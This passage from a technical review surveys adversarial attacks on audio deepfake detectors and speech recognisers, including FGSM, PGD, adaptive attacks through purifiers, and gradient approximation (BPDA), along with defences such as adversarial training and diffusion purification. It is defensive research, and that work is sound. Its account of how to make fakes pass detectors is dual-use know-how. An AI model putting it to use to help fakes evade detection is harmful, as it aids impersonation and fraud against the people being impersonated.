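The first detectors protected speaker verification systems, and researchers there call them spoofing countermeasures. Many researchers train and test them on data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs that work directly on the waveform. RawNet2 takes four seconds of sound, or 64,000 samples, and passes them through 20 fixed filters. Further layers extract features from each short frame, a recurrent network combines them into a representation of the whole clip, and the last layers compute a score from it. AASIST begins in a similar way but then uses attention to relate patterns in time to patterns in frequency.

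Other detectors compute a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each time and frequency, and process it much as an image classifier processes a picture. Many recent detectors use a self-supervised speech model such as Wav2Vec2 as their first stage.

Each design produces a single number $s(x)$ for a recording $x$. If a high score means genuine speech, the detector accepts everything above a threshold $\tau$. To pass off a fake, the attacker solves

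$$\underset{\delta}{\text{maximise}}\;\; s(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{size}(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

and succeeds once the score exceeds $\tau$. This is much easier than planting a sentence in a transcript, because there is no text to align with the audio and no decoder to steer from token to token. With only two labels, any error on a fake is also the label the attacker wants, so an untargeted attack is as good as a targeted one. Transfer should be easier too, since two detectors only have to make the same binary mistake.

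### Equal error rate

A detector can reject genuine speech or accept a fake. Raising the threshold makes it reject more genuine speech and accept fewer fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of these two errors are equal.

Suppose five genuine recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five fakes score 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector rejects one of the five genuine recordings and accepts one of the five fakes, so the EER is 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

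If an attacker raises the score of every fake by 0.4, the two error rates become equal at a threshold of 0.62. At that threshold the detector misclassifies two in five fakes and two in five genuine recordings, so the EER is 40%. But a detector in use keeps its old threshold of 0.4, and all five fakes pass. The EER under attack is calculated at a threshold adjusted to the attack, so it can understate the damage to a detector in use. An EER well above 50% means that the fakes tend to score higher than the genuine recordings.

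### Gradient attacks from 2019 to 2022

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* as the first study of its kind. They trained three detectors on data from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. Two were versions of LCNN, a compact convolutional network, and the third was SENet12, which has a different architecture. All three take a spectrogram as input.

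The simpler of their two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the detector's loss. The attack moves every value in the spectrogram up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss. The other attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps while keeping the total change to each value within $\epsilon$. Liu and colleagues then turned the altered spectrogram back into sound. The table gives equal error rates.

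| Detector | Parameters | No attack | FGSM, $\epsilon = 5$ | PGD, $\epsilon = 1$ | PGD, $\epsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | 10 million | 3.9% | 48.5% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, small | 0.51 million | 6.2% | 48.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 0.48 million | 6.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

A single step was enough to make all three detectors useless, although Carlini and Wagner had found it insufficient to make a chosen sentence appear in a transcript. Five listeners compared 50 pairs of original and altered recordings from the strongest attack on the large LCNN. When asked which recording in each pair matched a reference clip, they were right 48.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

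The attacks also transferred between all three detectors. Examples computed on the large LCNN transferred best, and they did more damage to the small LCNN than to SENet12. A follow-up paper, *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), reported that smoothing the input and training on adversarial examples both helped against such attacks.

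Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, used more varied data, combining three public datasets that contain fakes from over 100 generation methods. They used 50,000 fakes for training and 5,000 for testing. Two of their detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet, are small and work on spectral features. RawNet3 works on the waveform and has over 30 times as many parameters as either.

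They added a third attack, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the two labels. Ten volunteers helped them set the strength of each attack. These are the equal error rates at the lowest strength, where the volunteers noticed no distortion:

| Detector | No attack | FGSM | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 2.3% | 81.3% | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| SpecRNet | 2.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 68.3% |
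| RawNet3 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% | 74.3% |

FAB damaged RawNet3 more than it did the other two detectors, although RawNet3 might seem fairly robust from the FGSM and PGD results alone. A low error rate under one attack may therefore mean only that the attack is poorly suited to that detector. Kawa and colleagues altered both the genuine recordings and the fakes to push the detector towards the wrong label for each. The table therefore shows how detectors perform when every input is under attack, and doesn't show how many altered fakes would pass at a threshold chosen beforehand.

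In the transfer tests, LCNN had an average EER of 20% on examples computed on SpecRNet, and SpecRNet had 32% on examples computed on LCNN. RawNet3 averaged only 6% to 10% under attacks computed on the small detectors. Kawa and colleagues attribute the good transfer between LCNN and SpecRNet to their similar size, because switching to a different set of spectral features made little difference. But the two sets of features are closely related, and RawNet3 uses neither. The 2019 results also count against this explanation, since attacks transferred well from the large LCNN to detectors with about a twentieth of its parameters.

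Kawa and colleagues then retrained LCNN on adversarial examples. Their method picks the attack for each training step at random but favours those that the detector currently handles worst. After a step with attack $i$, it updates that attack's weight $w_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\min(\text{loss}_i,\, 1) + \tfrac{4}{5}\,w_i$$

For example, an attack with a loss of 0.7 has its weight raised from 0.2 to 0.3. The method then rescales the weights and blends them with fixed shares, including a third for unaltered recordings, so that no single attack dominates.

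| Recordings given to LCNN | Average EER before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| White-box attacks | 78.7% | about 12% |
| Attacks computed on SpecRNet | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Attacks computed on RawNet3 | 5.7% | 9.6% |

Retraining made the detector much more robust to white-box attacks, but its error rate on unaltered recordings, which Kawa and colleagues call "still satisfactory", is almost four times as high as before. Because of that increase, the retrained detector did worse than the original against the weak attacks from RawNet3.

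### Twelve detectors in one comparison

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared six detectors that work on raw audio with six that work on spectrograms. They trained all twelve on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, a collection of fakes made by audio language models. They also tested the detectors on two datasets left out of training, WaveFake and ASVspoof 5. They used both gradient attacks and changes that need no knowledge of the detector, such as pitch shifting, filtering and added noise.

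Without any attack, the raw-audio detectors had an average EER of 30% over the five datasets. Plain signal changes raised it to between 42% and 47%, FGSM to 62% and PGD to 87%. Two other gradient attacks, which look for the smallest sufficient change, left it just under 50%. These averages mix familiar and unfamiliar data, which give very different results:

| Change to the recordings | Average EER, ASVspoof 2019 (used in training) | Average EER, ASVspoof 5 (not used) |
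|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 43% |
| Pitch shifting | 16% | 65% |
| Filtering | 25% | 61% |
| Added noise | 22% | 71% |
| FGSM | 40% | 81% |
| PGD | 80% | 91% |

Uddin and colleagues say their detectors generalise well to datasets left out of training. But the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 43%, which is close to guessing, so the detectors had failed there before any attack. On the datasets used in training, simple changes to the audio weakened the detectors moderately, and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks weakened them far more.

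The spectrogram detectors did better without an attack, with an average EER of 19%, but their figures under attack are not reliable. The paper also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random genuine recording scores higher than a random fake. An EER of 21% implies an AUC of at least 0.62, but one pitch-shifting result has an EER of 21% and an AUC of 0.58. For ASVspoof 5, each spectrogram detector has the same figures under all four gradient attacks, which is hardly possible for four different methods.

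Some of the altered recordings would be of little use to an impersonator because their pitch was shifted by a full octave, which would make most people hard to recognise. Uddin and colleagues compared the altered and original audio numerically at mild settings, but they didn't run a listening test.

### Breaking detectors with ordinary processing

*DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested six open detectors and several commercial ones on genuine and fake recordings altered in 17 ways. Audio editing, compression and poor room acoustics routinely cause such changes without any intent to fool a detector. The attacks required no access to the models and no gradients.

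Altering the audio mainly reduced detectors' accuracy on genuine speech. The strongest open detector, which uses Wav2Vec2, correctly labelled 100% of genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019. Changing the playback speed cut this to 3%, although the detector still caught 99% of fakes altered in the same way. The two best commercial systems' accuracy on the genuine recordings fell from 100% to 14% and 25%. Fakes were harder to disguise, but one simple change cut a commercial system's accuracy on them from 94% to 13%.

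Calling the speed-changed recordings genuine slightly overstates the attack's success. Software that changes speed without changing pitch typically takes the speech apart and rebuilds it, which may leave traces like those of a speech synthesiser. A detector that reacts to such traces is responding to a real property of the file, even though a person spoke the words.

One of the same researchers later automated the search. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that Resemble AI runs against its own detector. The program has 35 types of processing, with about 110 settings in total. It tries each setting on a recording, then adds a second and a third step to those that change the detector's score the most. A chain of steps counts only if less than 15% of the words in Whisper's transcript change and a speaker recogniser still rates the voice as similar.

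The search covered 17,405 chains, of which 72% failed the quality check. The detector's score runs from 0 for genuine to 1 for fake, and the best two-step chain changed a genuine recording's score by 0.99. The 100 most effective chains all worked on genuine speech. The researchers suspect that the detector confuses ordinary degradation with the glitches of early speech synthesisers.

These results come from only eight recordings, four of them genuine. They show that damaging chains exist, but the 100 best of several thousand give little evidence of how often ordinary use would produce one. The study is also partly an attack and partly a test of everyday conditions, because each step is ordinary but the program chooses the combination by querying the detector. It would have been useful to report the share of randomly chosen chains that changed the verdict.

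### Adversarial weakness or poor generalisation

A detector may fail on an altered recording because it is vulnerable to carefully chosen perturbations, or because it never learned to handle recordings of that kind. ASVspoof 5 tested both at once. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber, while this one drew on a collection of recordings from over 4,000 people, made with many kinds of equipment. The organisers put much of the test audio through codecs, which compress sound for phone calls and streaming. Contributors also tuned their speech synthesisers against stand-in detectors. Seven of the 16 attacks in the test set add an adversarial filter.

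*Malafide* (2023) introduced a filter that targets detectors, while the filter from *Malacopula* (2024) mainly targets speaker verification. Under controlled conditions, AASIST could still detect speech passed through the *Malacopula* filter.

On this test, RawNet2 had an EER of 36.0% and AASIST 29.1%, though both had done well on earlier editions. The best entry limited to the supplied training data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and self-supervised models reached 2.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the varied recordings and more advanced fakes raised the two older designs' error rates, but their results are pooled, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the filters instead.

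*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.6% for a newer detector and breaks it down by codec and attack. The EER was between 2.9% and 3.5% for most codecs and 4.5% for the most compressed audio. It varied much more across attacks, from 0.5% to 7.7%. The highest EER came from an ordinary pretrained speech synthesiser with no adversarial filter, so an unfamiliar kind of fake was a bigger problem for this detector than any of the filters.

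*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) attributes the failures to genuine speech instead. Its detectors caught nearly all the fakes in ASVspoof 5 but rejected many compressed genuine recordings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector biased towards "fake" will catch nearly all fakes of any kind. The paper also says that only the genuine speech went through codecs, while Wang and colleagues say they compressed both genuine and fake speech. The paper's training experiments are more informative. Training on the challenge's own data halved the error rate, and adding noise, room echoes and similar distortions brought it below 5.56%, the best result for a single system in the challenge. Neither step involved adversarial examples, so much of the original failure was probably due to poor generalisation.

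Comparing the same fakes with and without an adversarial change is the cleanest way to tell whether a detector's errors come from the attack or from the synthesiser. The ASVspoof 5 test set allows this comparison because it includes some synthesisers both alone and with an adversarial filter. If the error rate rises only with the filter, the filter is responsible. If it is high in both cases, the detector has trouble with that synthesiser.

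Random noise as loud as the perturbation is another useful control. Uddin and colleagues' experiments nearly include it, because their noise and PGD perturbations covered similar ranges of amplitude. On ASVspoof 2019, where the recording conditions were familiar to the detectors, noise raised the raw-audio detectors' EER from 10% to 22%, while PGD raised it to 80%. Poor tolerance of noise can't explain a gap that large. These detectors are vulnerable to adversarial attacks on familiar data. They also generalise poorly to unfamiliar data, and the two problems add up when an attacker alters an unfamiliar recording.

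Retraining can also help distinguish the causes of a detector's errors. If its training data had too little variety, training on more kinds of recordings should improve its results on new ones. The retrained detector may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and researchers have to compute a new attack against it to find out.

More varied training data may not be enough for generalisation either. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that synthesisers, codecs and recording conditions combine in too many ways for any training set to cover, and that new combinations keep appearing after a detector is in use. Error rates measured on familiar synthesisers can therefore be misleading. The detector in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) had an EER of 0.83% when the fakes came from the same generators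 as its training data, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of practical robustness.

### Defences against unseen attacks

Researchers have mostly tested adversarially trained detectors against the attacks used in training. Kawa and colleagues tested their retrained LCNN against the same three attacks they had trained it on. Uddin and colleagues retrained four of their better detectors and report results on "unseen" data, by which they mean new datasets rather than new kinds of attack. The retrained detectors had average error rates of 28% on raw audio and 18% on spectrograms, close to their rates before retraining when no attack was used. On ASVspoof 5 they remained near chance, at 39% and 44%.

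The *DeePen* experiments give a better idea of whether training a detector on some signal changes protects it against others. Müller and colleagues retrained a Wav2Vec2 detector on all 17 changes, and its average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.9%. Training on just nine of them gave 94.6%. They conclude that the nine also protect against unseen changes, but they chose the nine after looking at results for all 17. Six of the eight omitted changes had also barely affected the detector before retraining, leaving its accuracy at about 95% or higher.

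Pitch shifting is the important exception. It had cut accuracy to 55%, and training on the nine changes raised this to 79% because they included a change of speed, which is closely related. Training on one change does not always help this much with another. Training on echoes improved accuracy on echoed audio by 33 percentage points, while training on any other single change improved it by at most 6.

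Training a detector on one new kind of fake can make it worse at detecting others. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) retrained detectors on FOICE, which generates a voice from a picture of a face. Their error rates on FOICE dropped sharply, but the study found a trade-off between this improvement and generalisation to other synthesis methods.

A defender can also process the recording before the detector receives it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one simple transformation worked fairly well against two gradient attacks on a particular detector, but left an EER of 54% under a third. The paper's own method remained effective against all three with a single setting for each detector. The researchers chose each setting for its average performance against the same three attacks,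 so a new attack might still succeed.

The best evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks comes from detectors built on self-supervised models. In the *Malafide* experiments, a system with such a detector withstood filters computed on other detectors, while one with RawNet2 did not. Nearly all the leading entries in the open part of ASVspoof 5 also used self-supervised features, and none of the 16 attacks in the test set had appeared in the challenge's training data. But the challenge organisers built their filters without access to the entrants' detectors, so these results, too, are about transferred attacks. RawNet3 also resisted transferred attacks well, but had an EER of 74% when Kawa and colleagues attacked it directly with FAB.

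## Cleaning the audio before recognition as a defence

People can follow speech through background noise, bad telephone lines and heavy compression, but most targeted perturbations do not survive even mild processing. Faint random noise broke Carlini and Wagner's examples, and 8-bit quantisation stopped most of Liu and colleagues' planted insults. A defender can exploit this difference by processing every recording before it reaches the recogniser, which researchers call purification. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the recogniser, the defender wants

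$$f(g(x+\delta)) \approx f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(g(x)) \approx f(x)$$

An audio cleaner must recover the speaker's real words after an attack without making recognition worse for ordinary users. Because the recogniser stays unchanged, the same cleaner could protect many models.

The weakness of this defence is that processing disrupts perturbations mainly when the attacker did not plan for it. Attackers can include a cleaner in the optimisation, as they did with simulated rooms, and search for a $\delta$ with $f(g(x+\delta)) = t$. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and it is the most important test here. A cleaner tested only on perturbations computed for the recogniser alone may not protect against attackers who know it is there.

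### An enhancement network trained on adversarial speech

Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings, so it is an obvious candidate for cleaning audio before recognition. In *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) put an enhancement network in front of DeepSpeech to separate the speech from whatever was mixed into it. The network is a U-Net, a design from image processing. Its first half shortens the waveform in stages and extracts features over increasingly long stretches of time. The second half restores the original length, and each of its stages also receives the features from the matching stage of the first half, which preserves fine detail. Yang and colleagues added attention to the second half so that the network can weigh earlier moments of the recording when it rebuilds the current one.

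They trained it on audiobook speech mixed with 40 kinds of everyday noise, then applied it to adversarial examples made with Yakura and Sakuma's method, which is designed to keep the attack working when the audio is played through a speaker. The table gives PESQ scores, which are automatic estimates of sound quality.

| | Everyday noise, PESQ | Adversarial speech, PESQ | Adversarial speech, signal-to-noise ratio |
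|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 1.97 | 1.31 | −1.5 dB |
| After, trained on everyday noise | 2.88 | 1.18 | 7.7 dB |
| After, with adversarial examples added to the training | – | 2.78 | 7.9 dB |

The ordinary enhancer removed much of the perturbation's energy but made the estimated quality of adversarial speech slightly worse. Adding adversarial examples to the training fixed this. The training objective combines the loss on a normal noisy input $x$ with the loss on a version altered by a single gradient step:

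$$\tilde{J} = \alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),\; y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the clean speech the network should output, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. With $\alpha = 0.34$, the adversarial version gets about two thirds of the weight.

For the recognition tests, the attacker's target was "open the door". One attack used gradients and the other an evolutionary search without gradients. These are the percentages of trials in which DeepSpeech produced exactly that phrase:

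| Attack and training | No enhancer | With the enhancer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, standard training | 90% | 83% |
| Gradients, adversarial training | 27% | 18% |
| Evolutionary search, standard training | 91% | 79% |
| Evolutionary search, adversarial training | 20% | 16% |

Most of the protection came from adversarial training. It lowered the attacks' success rate even without an enhancer, so Yang and colleagues must have retrained the recogniser as well. With that training, the enhancer cut the word error rate by only about two percentage points. The training used the same kinds of attack as the test, so the figures are weak evidence of protection against new kinds.

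Yang and colleagues then considered an attacker who can observe the inputs and outputs of both the enhancer and the recogniser. This attacker still succeeded every time but needed a much louder perturbation. For the gradient attack, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to −2.2 dB, so the perturbation's energy rose from 17% to 167% of the speech's. For the evolutionary attack, the ratio fell from 7.8 to −3.2 dB. The louder perturbation is harder to hide, although people would probably hear one at 7.6 dB too. A neural enhancer also gives attackers a new target, the enhanced speech itself.

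### Computing a gradient through the cleaner

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss for the cleaner and the recogniser together. By the chain rule, it is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(g(x)), t\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z\, \ell\big(f(z), t\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The last factor is the recogniser's usual gradient, evaluated at the cleaned audio. The matrix $J_g(x)$ gives how much each sample of the cleaned audio changes when a sample of the input changes.

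If the cleaner is a smooth function, as most neural enhancers are, the attacker can calculate $J_g$ exactly by differentiating through it. This doesn't work for a cleaner that rounds values or picks entries from a list, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can still run the real cleaner and replace only its derivative with an approximation, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest approximation treats the output as equal to the input, which makes $J_g$ the identity matrix. A more careful one uses the derivative of a smooth network trained to imitate the cleaner.

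A cleaner that adds random noise gives a different gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as attacks played aloud in real rooms average over many echoes. For some cleaners, the attacker must both approximate the gradient and average it.

An attack may also fail because the attacker's gradient is useless, an effect called gradient masking. The system then looks robust until somebody finds a better gradient. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with photographs that are compressed and decompressed before they reach an image classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after ten steps of each attack, when no colour value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 255.

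| Compressor | No attack | Attack that ignores the compressor | Gradient through the compressor | Identity approximation | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, set to high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

The attack that used the imitating network reduced accuracy to 1% against Hyperprior, a learned compressor that appears to give complete protection when tested only with its own gradient. Against CRDR, another learned compressor, the compressor's own gradient gave the strongest of the four attacks. No single attack is best against every cleaner, so a careful evaluation includes several and gives the worst result.

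Some warning signs can reveal a masked gradient before anyone has found a better attack. The attack on Hyperprior did no better with the compressor's gradient than with random numbers in its place. It also did worse than an attack that ignored the compressor. Its result is therefore not a sound measure of robustness, since an attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it. A very large perturbation should also defeat any system. When the limit was raised from 4 to 16 and the attack ran for 400 steps, accuracy with CRDR fell to 1.3%, while Hyperprior still appeared to keep 77.8%.

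CRDR's accuracy also depends on the number of steps. At the limit of 4, it was 36% after ten steps and 19% after 400. The second figure is the better estimate, so the table above overstates CRDR's accuracy.

Räber and colleagues argue that compressors resist attack better when they fill in realistic detail, such as plausible but inexact leaves in a photograph, instead of leaving a blur. After 400 attack steps, CRDR kept 19% accuracy at its high-realism setting and 8% at its low one. The high setting was also more accurate without an attack (62% against 46%), but it still kept a larger share of its accuracy under attack. Their experiments did not cover audio, where invented detail may be riskier than in photographs because a plausible consonant that the speaker never said can change a word.

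### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models, like the one that composed music for the attack on Seamless, can also fill in realistic detail. Their developers add known amounts of random noise to clean recordings and train a network to predict the noise. To clean an existing recording instead of generating a new one, a defender adds a small amount of noise, enough to mask the perturbation, and then runs only the model's last few noise-removal steps.

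After $n$ steps of adding noise, the recording is

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}\; z, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-\beta_i)$$

where $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta_i$ sets how much noise step $i$ adds. The share of the recording's variance that remains is $\bar{\alpha}_n$. The model then works backwards, using its network $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the noise:

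$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)\right) + \sigma_n z'$$

Each backward step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise $z'$ scaled by a small constant $\sigma_n$. After $n$ steps, the result goes to the recogniser.

DiffWave, a diffusion model for audio, has 200 steps, and $\beta_i$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The first four steps therefore keep (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0003)(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 99.9% of the variance. The added noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$ on the scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 0.003 is about a tenth as large, or roughly 20 dB quieter.

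The noise also covers quiet parts of the speech. A noise level of 0.032 is about 1,036 on the 16-bit scale, so speech with a root-mean-square level of 2,000 would have a signal-to-noise ratio of less than 6 dB. Many soft consonants would be weaker than the noise, and the model would have to infer them.

Noise can be much louder than a perturbation without destroying it. Suppose the perturbation shifts each of 16,000 samples up or down by 0.003. Its length as a vector is $0.003 \times \sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.38$, while the random noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.032. The perturbation is 12 times as large, so a system that responded to this pattern would still detect it easily. The defence works only if the denoiser and the recogniser together do not respond to the perturbation, and an adaptive attacker searches for one that they do respond to.

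### AudioPure on spoken digits

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced this method to audio as AudioPure in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023). They used it to protect classifiers that recognise spoken digits zero to nine, with three diffusion steps by default. They proved that each added step brings the distributions of clean and adversarial audio closer together, but not how close the distributions are after a given number of steps.

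The attacker knew the whole defence, computed gradients through the entire denoising process and took up to 100 steps. It could change each audio sample by at most 0.002, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale. The table shows how many digits the classifier got right.

| Defence | No attack | 10 steps | 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| Ordinary neural denoiser (Conv-TasNet) | 98% | 13% | 1% |
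| The same denoiser, trained further on adversarial examples | 90% | 52% | 41% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% |

Smoothing, filtering and resampling left the classifier with about 1% accuracy after 70 attack steps. The ordinary denoiser did no better, even though it was trained on adversarial examples computed on the unprotected classifier. AudioPure also kept 84% accuracy against attacks that limited the perturbation's total energy, compared with 65% for adversarial training. Adversarial training did better against a query-based attack, with 92% accuracy to AudioPure's 86%.

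The right number of diffusion steps depends on the size of the perturbation. These are accuracies after ten steps of the attack:

| Largest change to a sample | 1 diffusion step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

A single cleaning step works best against the faintest perturbation but is useless against the strongest. Ten steps lose about a third of the digits however weak the attack is. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the perturbation will be.

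Cleaning the waveform also worked better than cleaning a spectrogram with a diffusion model designed for images. The spectrogram version was slightly more accurate without an attack (99%), but the energy-limited attack reduced its accuracy to 49%.

Because AudioPure adds random noise, Wu and colleagues also averaged the attacker's gradients over several runs, but this made little difference. AudioPure kept most of its accuracy against both differentiation and averaging. There are still reasons to treat 84% as an upper limit. AudioPure's framework comes from DiffPure, a purifier for images, and Räber and colleagues report that researchers later defeated DiffPure with a better attack. Those researchers proposed an improved version, but it kept only about 20% accuracy when Räber and colleagues ran a small test with a somewhat larger perturbation.

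Another way to measure robustness is to prove that no perturbation below a certain energy can change the answer. Wu and colleagues could prove this for 40% of the digits, at about the energy limit of their attacks, by adding far more noise than in the main experiments. With that much noise, the system recognised only 45% of the digits even without an attack. The proof doesn't apply to the more accurate version, so its true robustness remains unknown.

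The results may also depend on how simple the task is. On another dataset, with four keywords and clips of varying length, accuracy was 91% without an attack and 61% under a ten-step attack.

### Whole sentences

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of cleaner on open transcription. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to plant a sentence in 900 Common Voice recordings, then cleaned the recordings with DiffWave and passed them to DeepSpeech. The attacker had full access to DeepSpeech but did not take the cleaner into account.

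The table shows the results for the 300 longest recordings, which last 6 to 7 seconds. The signal-to-noise ratios follow from DiffWave's settings for speech with a root-mean-square level of 2,000 and are not from the paper.

| Diffusion steps | Signal-to-noise ratio after adding noise | Characters wrong, clean speech | Characters wrong, attacked speech | Planted sentence produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
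| 0 | – | 14% | 75% | 94% |
| 1 | 16 dB | 26% | 64% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 11 dB | 35% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 dB | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 dB | 48% | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 dB | 53% | 56% | 0% |

Kühne and colleagues report that two steps "completely defend" against the attack, since the planted sentence never appeared in recordings of any length. But two steps did not recover the speaker's words, and 60% of the characters in the transcripts of attacked recordings were still wrong. The error rate on clean speech also rose from 14% to 35%, which would make most dictation unusable. One step adds fewer errors to clean speech and stops nearly as many attacks, with at most 1.3% of the planted sentences surviving at any length.

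The cleaner may have been poorly suited to the task. It appears to be the pretrained model that Wu and colleagues used on digits, and a model trained only on isolated digits would be bad at restoring sentences. A version trained on continuous speech might do less harm.

The perfect defence rate is also weaker evidence than AudioPure's 84%, because Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples fail under far milder processing than this, and Kühne and colleagues tried none of the adaptive methods. They also used the cleaner to detect attacks by comparing the transcripts before and after cleaning.

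### Which half of the process protects

Removing the noise takes far longer than adding it, so it matters how much the removal contributes. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, separated the two halves of AudioPure. Their target was a system that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The table gives the system's equal error rates with one diffusion step.

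| Processing | Genuine recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise added and removed | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Noise added only | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| Recording scaled as usual, no noise | 1.25% | 69.35% |

Nearly all the protection came from the added noise, and skipping the noise removal made the system about 11 times as fast. Bai and colleagues then trained a network to choose suitable noise for each recording, which lowered the error rate on genuine recordings to 1.75%.

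But the attacker in this comparison had computed the perturbations on the speaker verifier alone, so it doesn't show whether added noise would be enough against an attacker who accounted for the noise. Bai and colleagues also tested their own method against attackers who accounted for it, and describe its balance of protection, accuracy and speed as competitive. A recogniser may need the noise removal more than a speaker verifier does, because it has to identify every word rather than just the voice.

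### Cleaning only suspicious recordings

Cleaning can degrade harmless recordings, so if most recordings are harmless, a defender can avoid much of the damage by cleaning only those that look suspicious. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) applied this approach to a voice-cloning system that attacks had caused to imitate the wrong person. Diffusion purification reduced the success rate of one attack from 99.5% to 0.4% and of another from 100% to 2.3%, but it also made voices cloned from harmless samples less like the real speaker. The researchers therefore added a classifier to select which samples to clean. It detected every adversarial sample of the types it was trained on, but they left other types of attack for later work.

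A classifier like this must be trained on examples of attacks. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* avoids that by using the deepfake detector's scores. The method first cleans a recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. Light cleaning changes the score of an adversarial recording much more than that of an ordinary one. If the change is below a threshold set on ordinary recordings, the detector classifies the original recording. Otherwise, the method cleans the recording much more strongly, and the detector classifies the cleaned version.

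Audio needs especially light cleaning before it reaches a deepfake detector. A speech recogniser needs only the words to survive, but a deepfake detector relies on faint traces left by the synthesiser. Thorough cleaning can erase these traces and make a fake pass as genuine. To keep their diffusion model from turning fakes into natural-sounding recordings, the researchers trained it on both genuine and synthetic speech.

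The cleaning method reportedly remained effective against an attacker who knew about it, approximated its gradient and averaged over its randomness. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the approximation was, and research on audio codecs shows that an approximation can be far off.

### Neural codecs

Codecs such as MP3 discard what people are unlikely to hear, while a neural codec learns from data what to keep. For each short stretch of sound, its encoder produces a list of numbers, which the codec replaces with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error still left after the second, and so on. Using fewer codebooks gives a coarser result.

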